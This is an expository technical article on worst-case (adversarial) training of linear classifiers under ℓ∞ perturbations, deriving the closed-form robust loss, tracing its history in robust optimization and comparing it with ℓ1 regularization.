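# Worst-case training of linear classifiers under ℓ∞ perturbations: the closed-form loss, the reduced margin and the weaker signal

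## Linear classifiers, margins and an adversary who may change every feature a little

A linear classifier sorts objects into two classes by a weighted sum of their measured features. It is one of the oldest tools in statistics and machine learning, and is still used when there are many features and few examples, as in genetics. In worst-case training, which the literature mostly calls adversarial training, an adversary may alter each input slightly before it is classified. The learner looks for the classifier that performs best when every alteration does as much damage as possible.

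Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues recount in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that computer security researchers first studied such alterations in spam filters and malware detectors. Later work found them in image classification, voice recognition and question answering, where changes that a person can hardly see or hear lead an accurate model to a confident wrong answer. Adversarial training is now the standard defence for neural networks. Its theory is difficult for these networks, so much of it starts from the linear case, where exact results are possible.

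### The score margin and the losses

An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). These are the features: pixel brightnesses, say, or word counts. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1. The classifier consists of a weight vector w, with one weight per feature, and an intercept b. It computes the score

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

and predicts +1 when the score is positive, −1 when it is negative.

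The score margin is y(w·x + b), the score multiplied by the true label. It is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. For w = (2, −1, 2), b = 0 and x = (1, 1.5, 0.5), the score is 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the score margin is 1.5 if the label is +1 and −1.5 if the label is −1. Doubling w and b doubles every score margin without changing any prediction, so a large score margin does not by itself mean that an input lies far from the boundary between the classes.

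Many papers leave out the bias b, usually because one can add a constant feature equal to 1 and treat b as its weight. In adversarial training, this is safe only if the adversary cannot change the constant feature.

To choose w, the learner needs a loss that measures how badly the classifier does on each example. A margin loss φ depends only on the score margin and never increases as the margin grows. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, list the hinge loss and the logistic loss among the common choices. Several theoretical papers use a third, the linear loss −y w·x. The three compare as follows, where m is the score margin.

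| Score margin m | Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m) | Logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | Linear loss, −m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.20 | −1.5 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.0000003 | −15 |

The hinge loss stops decreasing once the score margin passes 1, and the logistic loss approaches zero without reaching it, but the linear loss has no lower bound. If a learner can lower it at all, scaling up the weights lowers it further, so the problem has no solution unless the size of the weights is limited. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) therefore impose a norm constraint that keeps every weight between −W and W. The linear loss is convenient because, as Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi point out, it gives the trained classifier a simple explicit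 form.

The empirical risk is the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ φ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

Ordinary training picks the w and b that make this average as small as possible.

### Three ways to measure a vector

Both the weights and the adversary's changes are vectors, and the results below depend heavily on how one measures their size. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For w = (2, −1, 2),

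‖w‖₁ = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5,  ‖w‖₂ = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3,  ‖w‖∞ = 2.

The norms of a vector with three entries stay close together, but they can differ widely when there are many entries. For example, a vector of 10,000 entries, each equal to 0.01, has an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.01, but an ℓ₂ norm of 1 and an ℓ₁ norm of 100, because the small entries add up.

Every norm has a dual norm. If a norm measures the size of inputs, the dual norm of the weights w is the largest score w·x that any input x of size at most 1 can reach. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) state in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other and that the ℓ₂ norm is its own dual.

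### The adversary's box

The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the input x, and no entry of δ may exceed ε in absolute value (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). The budget ε applies to each feature separately, so using it up on one feature leaves the full budget for all the others. The inputs the adversary can reach form a box of half-width ε centred on x, which is an interval for one feature, a square for two and a cube for three.

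*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) states that practitioners use the ℓ∞ limit most, but that theorists understand it less well than the alternatives. On the image collection CIFAR-10, the customary budget is 8/255, so each colour value of each pixel may move by up to eight steps on its scale from 0 to 255. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 features. If the adversary uses the full budget on every feature, no entry of δ exceeds 0.032, but the ℓ₂ length of δ is about 1.74. The usual ℓ₂ benchmark on the same images allows a length of 0.5.

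The adversary knows w, b and the label, and cannot change any of them. Nor does the adversary tamper with the training data. The learner has clean examples and, as Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi describe it, imitates on them the perturbations that might come at test time. Averaging the worst losses gives the robust empirical risk, and worst-case training minimizes it:

min over w, b of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of φ(yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)).

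The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a fixed candidate w and b, the adversary chooses, separately for each training example, the perturbation in that example's box with the highest loss. The average of these losses is the candidate's score, and the outer minimum is taken over all candidates. Whenever the learner changes w, the adversary chooses again. With ε = 0, the boxes shrink to points and the formula is the ordinary empirical risk.

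### Why the inner maximum looks hard

Done directly, worst-case training requires solving one optimization problem per training example for every candidate w. With 50,000 training images and a thousand steps of gradient descent, that makes 50 million searches, each over 3,072 variables. Checking every corner of the box instead is infeasible, because it has 2³⁰⁷² corners.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) note in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* that even checking whether a given neural network is robust at a single input is NP-hard. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Practitioners therefore use approximate attacks. The fastest takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss, while projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and pulls the result back into the box whenever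 it leaves. Each step needs another pass through the network, so adversarial training still takes far more computation than ordinary training. Kumano (2026) starts from this problem in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*.

An approximate attack finds some bad perturbation, but a worse one may exist, so the learner minimizes only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) warns that the training objective looks best where the attack is weakest, so training can favor models that only seem robust.

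For a linear classifier with a margin loss, the inner maximum has an exact formula, so none of this applies. If the loss is also convex, as the hinge, logistic and linear losses are, training is a single convex minimization over w and b, in which every local minimum is global. The minimization can still be slow when there are many features. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the analogous regression problem on the genomes of 504 lines of wheat, a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day. Their specialized solver took less than five minutes.

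### Two Gaussian classes

We need an assumption about how the data are distributed to say how well a trained classifier does on new data. The most popular choice in this field is the two-Gaussian model, which Schmidt and colleagues brought into the study of adversarial robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input then comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The two classes therefore form clouds of the same shape around μ and −μ. Schmidt and colleagues used the same variance σ² in every direction, and later authors allowed general Σ.

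The two-Gaussian model is not meant to be a realistic description of photographs. Schmidt and colleagues defend its simplicity by arguing that their main result is a lower bound, so if robust learning is hard in this model, it is also hard in any richer setting that includes the model as a special case. This argument applies only to negative results, and a favourable result in the model may not hold for real data. Kumano's October 2026 analysis of transformers still uses a version of the model.

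It also suits linear classifiers well. Without an adversary, the best rule of any kind is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ, so considering only linear rules does not exclude the best one.

The task's difficulty depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the distance between the two means relative to the spread of the data. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) defines this ratio as 2√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). The lowest error any rule can achieve is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds half the ratio. The factor of two is a convention from older work on linear discriminant analysis.

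With one feature, the ratio is 2μ/σ. Min and colleagues plot the case μ = 1, σ = 2. The means are −1 and +1, so the distance between them is 2. The standard deviation is also 2, so the ratio is 1. The best rule uses the sign of x as its prediction. It fails on a positive example when noise puts the input more than 1, or half a standard deviation, below its mean, which happens 30.9% of the time. By symmetry, the error rate is the same for negative examples. If σ is 0.5 instead, the ratio rises to 4 and the error falls to 2.3%.

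A high ratio can also come from many weak features. Suppose there are 400 independent features, each with means ±0.1 and standard deviation 1. Each alone gives an error of 46%, barely better than a coin flip. Their sum has a ratio of 4 and the same 2.3% error as before. But an adversary who can change each feature by 0.1 can move one class mean to the midpoint between the two.

### Clean error and robust error

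The clean error of a classifier is the share of unperturbed test points that it gets wrong. Many papers call this the "standard error", which is unrelated to the standard error of an estimate in statistics. The robust error is the share of test points that the classifier gets wrong under at least one perturbation within the budget. Since the adversary may leave a point unchanged, the robust error is never below the clean error.

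In the one-feature example with μ = 1 and σ = 2, an adversary with a budget of 0.5 can make the rule that predicts the sign of x misclassify any positive example with x below 0.5, by pushing x below zero. The clean error is still 30.9%, but the robust error is 40.1%. At a budget of 1, the robust error reaches 50%. A rule that always answers +1 also has a robust error of 50%, because no perturbation can change its answer and half the data is positive.

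For neural networks, the gap between clean and robust error is wide. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 98 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget and found a mean clean error of 12.5% and a mean robust error of 46.6%. The most robust model had a clean error of 6.4% and a robust error of 24.7%, while the best ordinary model on the same images has a clean error of 0.5%. These robust errors come from a fixed set of four attacks, so they are lower bounds on the true ones. For a linear classifier, one can compute the robust error exactly by checking each test point.

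In their 2020 work, Chen and colleagues and Min and colleagues prove most of their theorems about the average linear loss on clean test data, which is a different measure from the clean error. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes that loss ten times larger in magnitude but leaves the clean error unchanged. A classifier can therefore get worse by one measure while staying the same, or even improving, by the other.

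## How the worst-case loss gets a closed form, from 1999

A linear classifier's score is a sum with one term per feature, and the adversary can change each feature independently within a fixed limit. The search over a box with 2ᵈ corners therefore splits into d problems, one per feature, and the sign of each feature's weight determines the solution.

### The derivation

For fixed w and b and one labelled example (x, y), the adversary looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss φ(y(w·(x + δ) + b)), where no entry of δ can exceed ε in absolute value.

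A margin loss never increases with the score margin. Whichever perturbation gives the smallest margin therefore also gives the largest loss, and the exact shape of φ does not matter:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of φ(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = φ(min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y(w·(x + δ) + b)).

Awasthi and colleagues build on this exchange, which they credit to a 2019 paper by Yin and co-authors. It leaves the adversary with a simpler task, to make the margin small. Written out, the margin at the perturbed point is

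y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y w₁δ₁ + … + y w_dδ_d.

The first term is the score margin of the clean example, which the adversary cannot change. Each of the others contains a single entry of δ, and that entry may take any value between −ε and ε whatever the others do. So the adversary can minimize the terms one at a time. As a function of δⱼ, the term y wⱼδⱼ is a straight line, and its lowest point on the interval lies at one end: at −ε if y wⱼ is positive, at +ε if it is negative. Hence

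δⱼ = −yε sign(wⱼ),

and the term equals −ε|wⱼ|. If wⱼ is zero, the feature does not affect the score and any δⱼ will do. Adding up the d terms gives the worst loss:

φ(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁).

The expression inside φ is the robust margin.

The worst perturbation depends on the label and the signs of the weights, but not on x. Every positive example moves by the same vector, −ε sign(w), and every negative example by its opposite. The reduction ε‖w‖₁ is also the same for all examples, so the learner computes it once per training step and subtracts it from every margin. A thousand training steps take a thousand sums of absolute values instead of the 50 million searches counted earlier.

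### Hölder's inequality and other budgets

A shorter proof uses Hölder's inequality, which states that |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = ∞ and q = 1, it gives

y w·δ ≥ −‖w‖₁‖δ‖∞ ≥ −ε‖w‖₁.

No perturbation within the budget can lower the margin by more than ε‖w‖₁, and the sign vector above lowers it by exactly that much, so the smallest margin is y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi argue this way because the inequality covers every ℓp budget. If the adversary must keep ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, the worst loss is φ(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_q), where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. They state the result for convex decreasing losses, but the proof does not use convexity.

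The worst perturbation depends on the norm. Under an ℓ₂ limit, the adversary moves straight towards the boundary, along −y w. Under an ℓ₁ limit, it puts the whole perturbation on the feature with the largest weight. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2022) covers all cases with one expression, −yε v/‖v‖. Here v is a subgradient of the dual norm at w, meaning a vector of size at most 1 for which w·v equals the dual norm of w. Under an ℓ∞ limit, v = sign(w) is such a vector, and the expression reduces to the one derived above.

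### A small example

Let w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0, x = (1, 0.5, −1) and y = +1. The score margin is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and ‖w‖₁ = 3.5. With a budget of 0.2, the adversary lowers the first and third features and raises the second, so x becomes (0.8, 0.7, −1.2). The new margin is 1.6 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.3, which agrees with 1.0 − 0.2 × 3.5. The logistic loss rises from 0.313 to 0.554, and the hinge loss from 0 to 0.7.

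A limit of 0.2 in the other two norms does less damage to the same example.

| Norm limited to 0.2 | Worst perturbation | Reduction in margin | Robust margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.554 |
| ℓ₂ | (−0.175, 0.087, −0.044) | 0.2 × 2.29 = 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.459 |
| ℓ₁ | (−0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 × 2 = 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.437 |

The robust margin under the ℓ∞ limit reaches zero at ε = 1.0/3.5 ≈ 0.286, which is the ℓ∞ margin of the example. The classifier stays correct for every smaller ε, and for every larger ε some perturbation makes it misclassify the example. Doubling w doubles both the score margin and ‖w‖₁, so the ℓ∞ margin stays at 0.286. However, the robust margin at ε = 0.2 doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, which lowers the logistic loss without making the classifier more robust.

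### Training remains convex

If φ is convex, the robust empirical risk is convex in w and b. This can be proved without the closed form. For any fixed δ, the loss φ(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) is convex in w and b because it is a convex function of a linear expression in them. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these losses over the allowed δ, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Averaging over the examples preserves convexity.

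The second proof starts from the closed form. The robust margin is a linear expression minus a norm, so it is concave in w and b. Applying a convex function that never increases to a concave function gives a convex function. In *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026) prove convexity this way for the hinge loss with an ℓ₂ budget ρᵢ that may differ between examples. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss plus a penalty on ‖w‖₂². That penalty makes their problem strongly convex, so it has exactly one solution.

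The term ε‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero, which slows down simple gradient methods. With the hinge loss, one can remove the kinks by introducing an upper bound uⱼ on each |wⱼ| and a variable ξᵢ for each example's loss. Worst-case training then becomes a linear program:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε(u₁ + … + u_d) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ.

With an ℓ₂ budget, the same steps lead to a second-order cone program, a slightly more general problem that standard solvers also handle. Nguyen and colleagues speed up the optimization by screening for training examples whose whole ball of possible inputs must end up on one side of the line where the margin equals 1. The robust hinge loss is zero on the safe side, while on the other side it has no kink and the example's influence on the solution is known in advance. In both cases, the solver can stop tracking the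 example without changing the final classifier.

### Why many small weights are costly

As the box around a correctly classified point grows, it touches the boundary between the classes. If no weight is zero, it first touches at a single corner, which is the point the worst perturbation reaches. In the example, this corner is (0.714, 0.786, −1.286), where the score is zero. The half-width of the box is then the ℓ∞ distance from the original point to the boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁. A growing ball would touch the boundary when its radius equals the Euclidean distance, |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂.

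The ratio between the two norms depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weight. For any w with d entries,

‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂.

The left side is an equality when only one weight is nonzero, and the right side when all weights have the same absolute value. Take the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 and a weight vector of ℓ₂ length 1. If all the weight is on one feature, the adversary can lower the margin by 0.031. If all features have equal weights, the adversary can lower it by 1.74, about 55 times as much, even though each weight is only 0.018.

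Spreading the weights can still be better overall, because combining many weak features averages out their noise, as in the earlier example with 400 of them. This gain can exceed the margin the adversary removes. The closed form gives the reduction in margin, but the gain from averaging depends on the data.

### From distances to uncertain data

The dual norm entered linear classification as part of a formula for distance, in a problem with no adversary. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) looked for a plane between two sets of points that no plane separates perfectly. He minimized the sum of the distances from the misclassified points to the plane, in any norm the user chose. Earlier methods had minimized substitutes for these distances, but Mangasarian used an exact expression for the projection of a point onto a plane. The journal version appeared in *Operations Research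 Letters* (1999).

Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, write the distance from a point to a plane as the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights. They note that the formula was already known in other fields, and that Mangasarian seems to have been the first to use it explicitly for linear classification. In the ℓ∞ norm, this distance is the smallest perturbation budget that moves the point onto the plane. Mangasarian's 1999 paper therefore contains the geometry of the closed form, but not the worst-case loss.

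Mangasarian's training problem is also much harder. Setting w = 0 and b = 0 makes every misclassification term vanish, so one has to exclude this useless solution by requiring the dual norm of w to equal 1. The vectors that meet this requirement form the surface of a ball, which is not a convex set. For distances in the ℓ₁ norm, the ball is a cube with 2d flat faces, and solving one linear program per face is enough. For every other norm, including ℓ∞, Mangasarian showed that a related decision problem is NP-complete. Audet and colleagues solved the ℓ∞ case exactly by integer programming. For 2,000 points, the average time grew from 0.8 seconds with 4 features to 22 minutes with 13, and a single problem with 100,000 points and 10 features took about 84 hours. Worst-case training with the hinge or logistic loss doesn't need the requirement on w, because setting w = 0 and b = 0 gives every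 example a positive loss φ(0), which is 1 for the hinge loss and 0.69 for the logistic loss.

The adversary's role came from robust optimization, a branch of mathematical programming in which a solution must satisfy its constraints for every value the uncertain data might take. *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems* (El Ghaoui, October 2002) presented the support vector machine in these terms. If each data point lies somewhere in a sphere of radius ρ around its recorded position, the standard support vector machine for separable data finds the plane that keeps every sphere on its correct side for the largest possible ρ. El Ghaoui then replaced the spheres with cubes. A plane keeps every cube of half-width ρ on its correct side if each score margin is at least ρ‖w‖₁. Scaling w so that the smallest margin is 1 makes the largest possible ρ equal to 1/‖w‖₁. The best plane therefore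 minimizes ‖w‖₁ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for all i, which is a linear program.

The 2002 version applies only to data that a plane can separate. A year later, El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis dropped this restriction in a Berkeley technical report, *Robust Classification with Interval Data*. Santosa (2005), in *Learning from Data with Uncertainty*, describes their model. Each feature of each example comes with its own error scale σᵢⱼ, and a global factor ρ multiplies them all, so the true value lies within ρσᵢⱼ of the recorded one. The worst total hinge loss is then

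Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ρ Σⱼ σᵢⱼ|wⱼ|).

If every σᵢⱼ is 1, this is the closed form for the hinge loss with ε = ρ. The report also covered the logistic loss. Its perturbations were measurement errors, but the algebra is the same when an opponent chooses them.

Nineteen years later, Maurya and colleagues list no earlier result for the hinge loss under a general norm. The interval model already covered the ℓ∞ case, and the derivation for other norms needs only Hölder's inequality. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* had already treated the linear bound as a classic result in 2018. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) studied a different kind of budget, which limits the perturbations of all the training examples jointly and so links the adversary to regularization.

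A guarantee against uncertain data has to hold for every point in the uncertainty sphere, so the norm term must be subtracted from the margin. A model by Trafalis and Alwazzi does this, subtracting r‖w‖₂, where r is the radius of the sphere. Santosa's later classifier adds the term instead, requiring y(w·x + b) + r‖w‖₂ ≥ 1 − t, where t is the permitted shortfall. This constraint describes the best case, since it is met if any point in the sphere has the required margin. Santosa contrasts the two models and reports as an advantage that the margin of separation grows by 2r in the new one, while it shrinks by 2r in the earlier one. The plus sign also makes the constraint nonconvex.

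### An adversary who deletes features

*Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) belongs to the same line of work but has a different adversary. For each example, the adversary chooses a limited set of features and sets them to zero. For instance, a spammer may avoid telltale words, or a hospital may skip some of a patient's tests.

If all features count equally and the adversary may delete N of them, it does the most damage by removing the N largest positive terms among the y wⱼxⱼ. The damage depends on x, not on ‖w‖₁. In the three-feature example, the terms are 2, −0.5 and −0.5. Deleting the first feature changes the margin from 1.0 to −1.0, while an ℓ∞ adversary would have to perturb all three features by more than 0.286 to change the prediction.

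Feature deletion and ℓ∞ perturbations favor opposite kinds of classifier. A sparse classifier may lose everything it relies on when one feature is deleted, so Dekel and colleagues impose ‖w‖∞ ≤ C to spread the weight across as many features as possible. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, however, dense weights lose more margin than sparse weights with the same ℓ₂ norm. A classifier trained against one adversary may therefore be weak against the other.

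Their direct formulation has one constraint for every set of features the adversary might leave intact, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of features. They replace it with a linear program of manageable size, which is exact when all features count equally. For corrupted features, they assume zero-mean random noise replaces the chosen features. This noise partly cancels out, unlike the coordinated changes that produce the term ε‖w‖₁.

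### What the formula requires

The formula first requires a loss that never increases with the margin. The loss need not be convex, although convexity matters for training. The formula therefore also holds for the loss that counts errors, which is 1 if the margin is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. With this loss, the formula gives the exact robust error on test data, because some perturbation causes an error exactly when the robust margin is zero or negative. The squared loss (1 − m)² doesn't meet the requirement because it increases once the margin m exceeds 1, so the adversary may do more damage by raising the margin than by lowering it.

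If each feature j has its own budget εⱼ, the reduction in margin is Σⱼ εⱼ|wⱼ|. A constant feature that stands in for the intercept needs a budget of zero. Nguyen and colleagues drop the intercept "without loss of generality" by adding a constant feature to every input, but their uncertainty ball then covers that feature too, so the reduction in margin becomes ρ√(‖w‖₂² + b²) instead of ρ‖w‖₂. In the ℓ∞ case, the same step replaces ε‖w‖₁ with ε(‖w‖₁ + |b|). With ‖w‖₁ = 3.5, b = 10 and ε = 0.2, the reduction would be 2.7 instead of 0.7, and training would push the intercept towards zero unnecessarily.

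#### Features with a fixed range

Many features have a natural range. If a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, the adversary must keep each coordinate of x + δ within that range. The set of possible inputs is still a box, but it is no longer centred on x. The coordinates remain independent, so the same derivation gives a smaller reduction in the margin, Σⱼ rⱼ|wⱼ|, where rⱼ is the furthest the adversary can move xⱼ in the harmful direction. This distance is min(ε, xⱼ) if y wⱼ is positive and min(ε, 1 − xⱼ) if it is negative.

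With the same weights, x = (1, 0.9, 0.1), y = +1 and ε = 0.2, the score margin is 1.15. The adversary can lower the first feature by the full 0.2, but can raise the second and lower the third by only 0.1 each. The margin therefore falls by 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.55, to 0.60, whereas the standard formula gives 0.45.

With clipping, ε‖w‖₁ overstates how much the adversary can reduce the margin. Training with it still gives a valid guarantee, but it also guards against images that cannot occur. The difference can be large for scanned handwriting, where most pixels are pure black and the adversary can only brighten them. The exact reduction takes little more computation and keeps the training problem convex, but it varies from example to example, so a single sum of absolute weights can't be used for the whole training set. Rounding to whole brightness levels changes nothing at the customary budget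 of eight levels, because the worst perturbation already moves each pixel by eight full levels or to the end of its range.

#### More than two classes

With several classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector w_k and an intercept b_k for each class k, and predicts the class with the highest score. The true class y leads a rival k by

g_k = (w_y − w_k)·x + b_y − b_k.

Each lead is linear in x, so the adversary can reduce it to g_k − ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁ and no further. The adversary needs to overturn only one lead to cause an error, so checking the rivals one by one still gives the exact robust error.

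Whether the worst-case loss has a closed form depends on how the loss combines the rivals. One multiclass hinge loss counts only the strongest rival, taking the largest of the terms max(0, 1 − g_k). The maximum over perturbations and the maximum over rivals can be taken in either order, so the worst-case loss is the largest of the terms max(0, 1 − g_k + ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, is ln(1 + Σ_k e^(−g_k)), which sums over all rivals. The adversary must choose one perturbation for the whole sum, and the perturbation that most reduces the true class's margin over one rival may increase its margin over another.

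An example with two features and three classes shows the conflict. Let the true class have weights (0, 0) and intercept 1, and let the rivals have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and intercepts of 0. At x = (0, 0), the true class leads both rivals by 1, and the cross-entropy is 0.551. With ε = 0.5, the perturbation (0.5, 0.5) reduces the lead over the first rival to 0 but leaves the lead over the second at 1, and (0.5, −0.5) does the reverse. The worst cross-entropy over the box is 0.862. Using both worst leads at once gives ln 3 = 1.099, a loss that no single perturbation in the box can produce.

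This value is only an upper bound on the worst loss, though a learner can still train on it safely. With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss and the closed form holds again. Some hinge losses have the same problem. The multiclass support vector machine of Weston and Watkins, which Santosa describes, adds up the shortfalls against all rivals, and the sum creates the same conflict as in cross-entropy. With a required lead of 1, the true worst loss in the example is 1, but the separate bounds add up to 2.

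### One hidden layer is enough to lose the formula

Finally, the score must be linear in the features the adversary changes. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel is linear only in transformed features, where the box around x becomes a curved region. *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers* (2017) therefore uses bounds on that region instead. In a neural network, the slope of the score varies within the box.

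The fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack on neural networks, is optimal for a linear classifier with the logistic loss. It moves each feature by −yε sign(wⱼ), which reaches the worst corner of the ℓ∞ ball. With the hinge loss, the method can fail. If the score margin is 1.2, the loss is flat at x and the gradient is zero, so the attack does not move, even though the worst-case loss is 0.5 when ε‖w‖₁ = 0.7. Attacking the margin directly solves this problem for a linear classifier, but in a network the margin itself can be flat at x and fall steeply nearby.

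The *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* paper, by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, extends the linear bound as far as it will go. Let f be the lead of the wrong class over the right one in a two-class network. Following the gradient along the line from x to the perturbed point gives

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁,

where the maximum runs over the whole box. For a linear classifier, the gradient is constant, and the right-hand side is the closed form. For a network, finding the maximum is itself a hard problem. With one hidden layer, the gradient depends on x only through the slopes of the hidden units, which lie between 0 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let these slopes take any values in that range, whether or not some input produces them, and then relax the resulting problem to a semidefinite program, which is convex. Each step can loosen the bound. Their network for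 the handwritten digits of MNIST had a clean error of 4.2%, and the certificate guaranteed a robust error of at most 35% at ε = 0.1. The true robust error could be anywhere below that.

A fast exact formula is unlikely for networks with hidden units, because finding the worst case can require solving an NP-hard problem. Take a graph whose nodes are the features, and give the network two hidden units for each edge between nodes i and j, one that outputs max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) and one that outputs max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ). These add up to |xᵢ − xⱼ|, and the network outputs the sum over all edges. Let each feature range from −1 to 1. The sum is convex, so it has a maximum at a corner of the box, where an edge contributes 2 if its ends have opposite signs and 0 if they agree. Maximizing the output therefore means dividing the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is the maximum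 cut problem.

Maurya and colleagues write the loss of a two-layer network as a difference of two convex functions and state that the standard algorithm for such problems finds the global optimum. In general, that algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a point where no small step improves the objective. By the same construction, a fast version that always found the worst perturbation would also solve maximum cut.

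In 2025 and 2026, practitioners still used attacks instead of a formula to train and test deep networks, such as those that Bunzel compared. For a linear classifier with two classes, no attack can improve on the perturbation −yε sign(w).

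## Is the adversary just ℓ1 regularization? Answers from 2009 to 2026

The worst perturbation lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁. Statisticians already used the same norm in ℓ1 regularization, where the learner chooses a coefficient λ and adds the penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the training objective. The penalty keeps the weights small and sets many of them to exactly zero, which helps when there are more features than examples. The best-known example is the Lasso, which adds this penalty to the squared error in linear regression.

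Worst-case training is sometimes equivalent to ℓ1 regularization, and choosing a budget is then another way of choosing λ. Whether the two are equivalent depends on the loss and on how the adversary may divide the budget among the training examples.

### Inside and outside the loss

Write mᵢ for the score margin of example i. The two objectives are

worst-case training: (1/n) Σᵢ φ(mᵢ − ε‖w‖₁)

ℓ1 regularization: (1/n) Σᵢ φ(mᵢ) + λ‖w‖₁.

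Let sᵢ = −φ′(mᵢ − ε‖w‖₁) be the steepness of the loss at the robust margin, and tᵢ = −φ′(mᵢ) its steepness at the score margin. For a nonzero weight wⱼ, the derivatives are

worst-case training: (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(ε sign(wⱼ) − yᵢxᵢⱼ)

ℓ1 regularization: λ sign(wⱼ) − (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ.

The sign(wⱼ) terms pull wⱼ towards zero. Under ℓ1 regularization, the strength of this pull is always λ. In worst-case training, it is ε times the average of the sᵢ, so each example contributes in proportion to the slope of its loss. The table shows this for ε = 0.2 and ‖w‖₁ = 3.5, which together lower each margin by 0.7.

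| Score margin | Robust margin | Steepness of logistic loss | Pull, logistic loss | Pull, hinge loss | Pull of ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.7 | 0.846 | 0.169 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.426 | 0.085 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.091 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.2 |

With the logistic loss, the misclassified example's pull is about 170 times that of the most confidently classified one. If these four examples were the whole training set, the average pull would be 0.068, about a third of the ℓ1 penalty's.

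Setting λ to 0.068 would still not make the objectives equivalent, because the adversary also changes how much each example contributes to the rest of the derivative. The perturbation makes the logistic loss twice as steep for an example with a score margin of 6, but only 1.16 times as steep for one with a margin of −1. Worst-case training therefore gives relatively more influence to examples that the classifier already gets right.

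The hinge and logistic losses have slopes of at most 1 in magnitude, so φ(m − ε‖w‖₁) ≤ φ(m) + ε‖w‖₁. The ℓ1-regularized loss with λ = ε is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and often a loose one. Suppose there is one feature, and yx = 0.3 for every example. An adversary with a budget of 0.2 leaves a usable signal of 0.1, so worst-case training gives the feature a positive weight. With the logistic loss and λ = 0.2, ℓ1 regularization sets the weight to zero, because increasing the weight from zero lowers the loss at a rate of only 0.15 and raises the penalty at a rate of 0.2.

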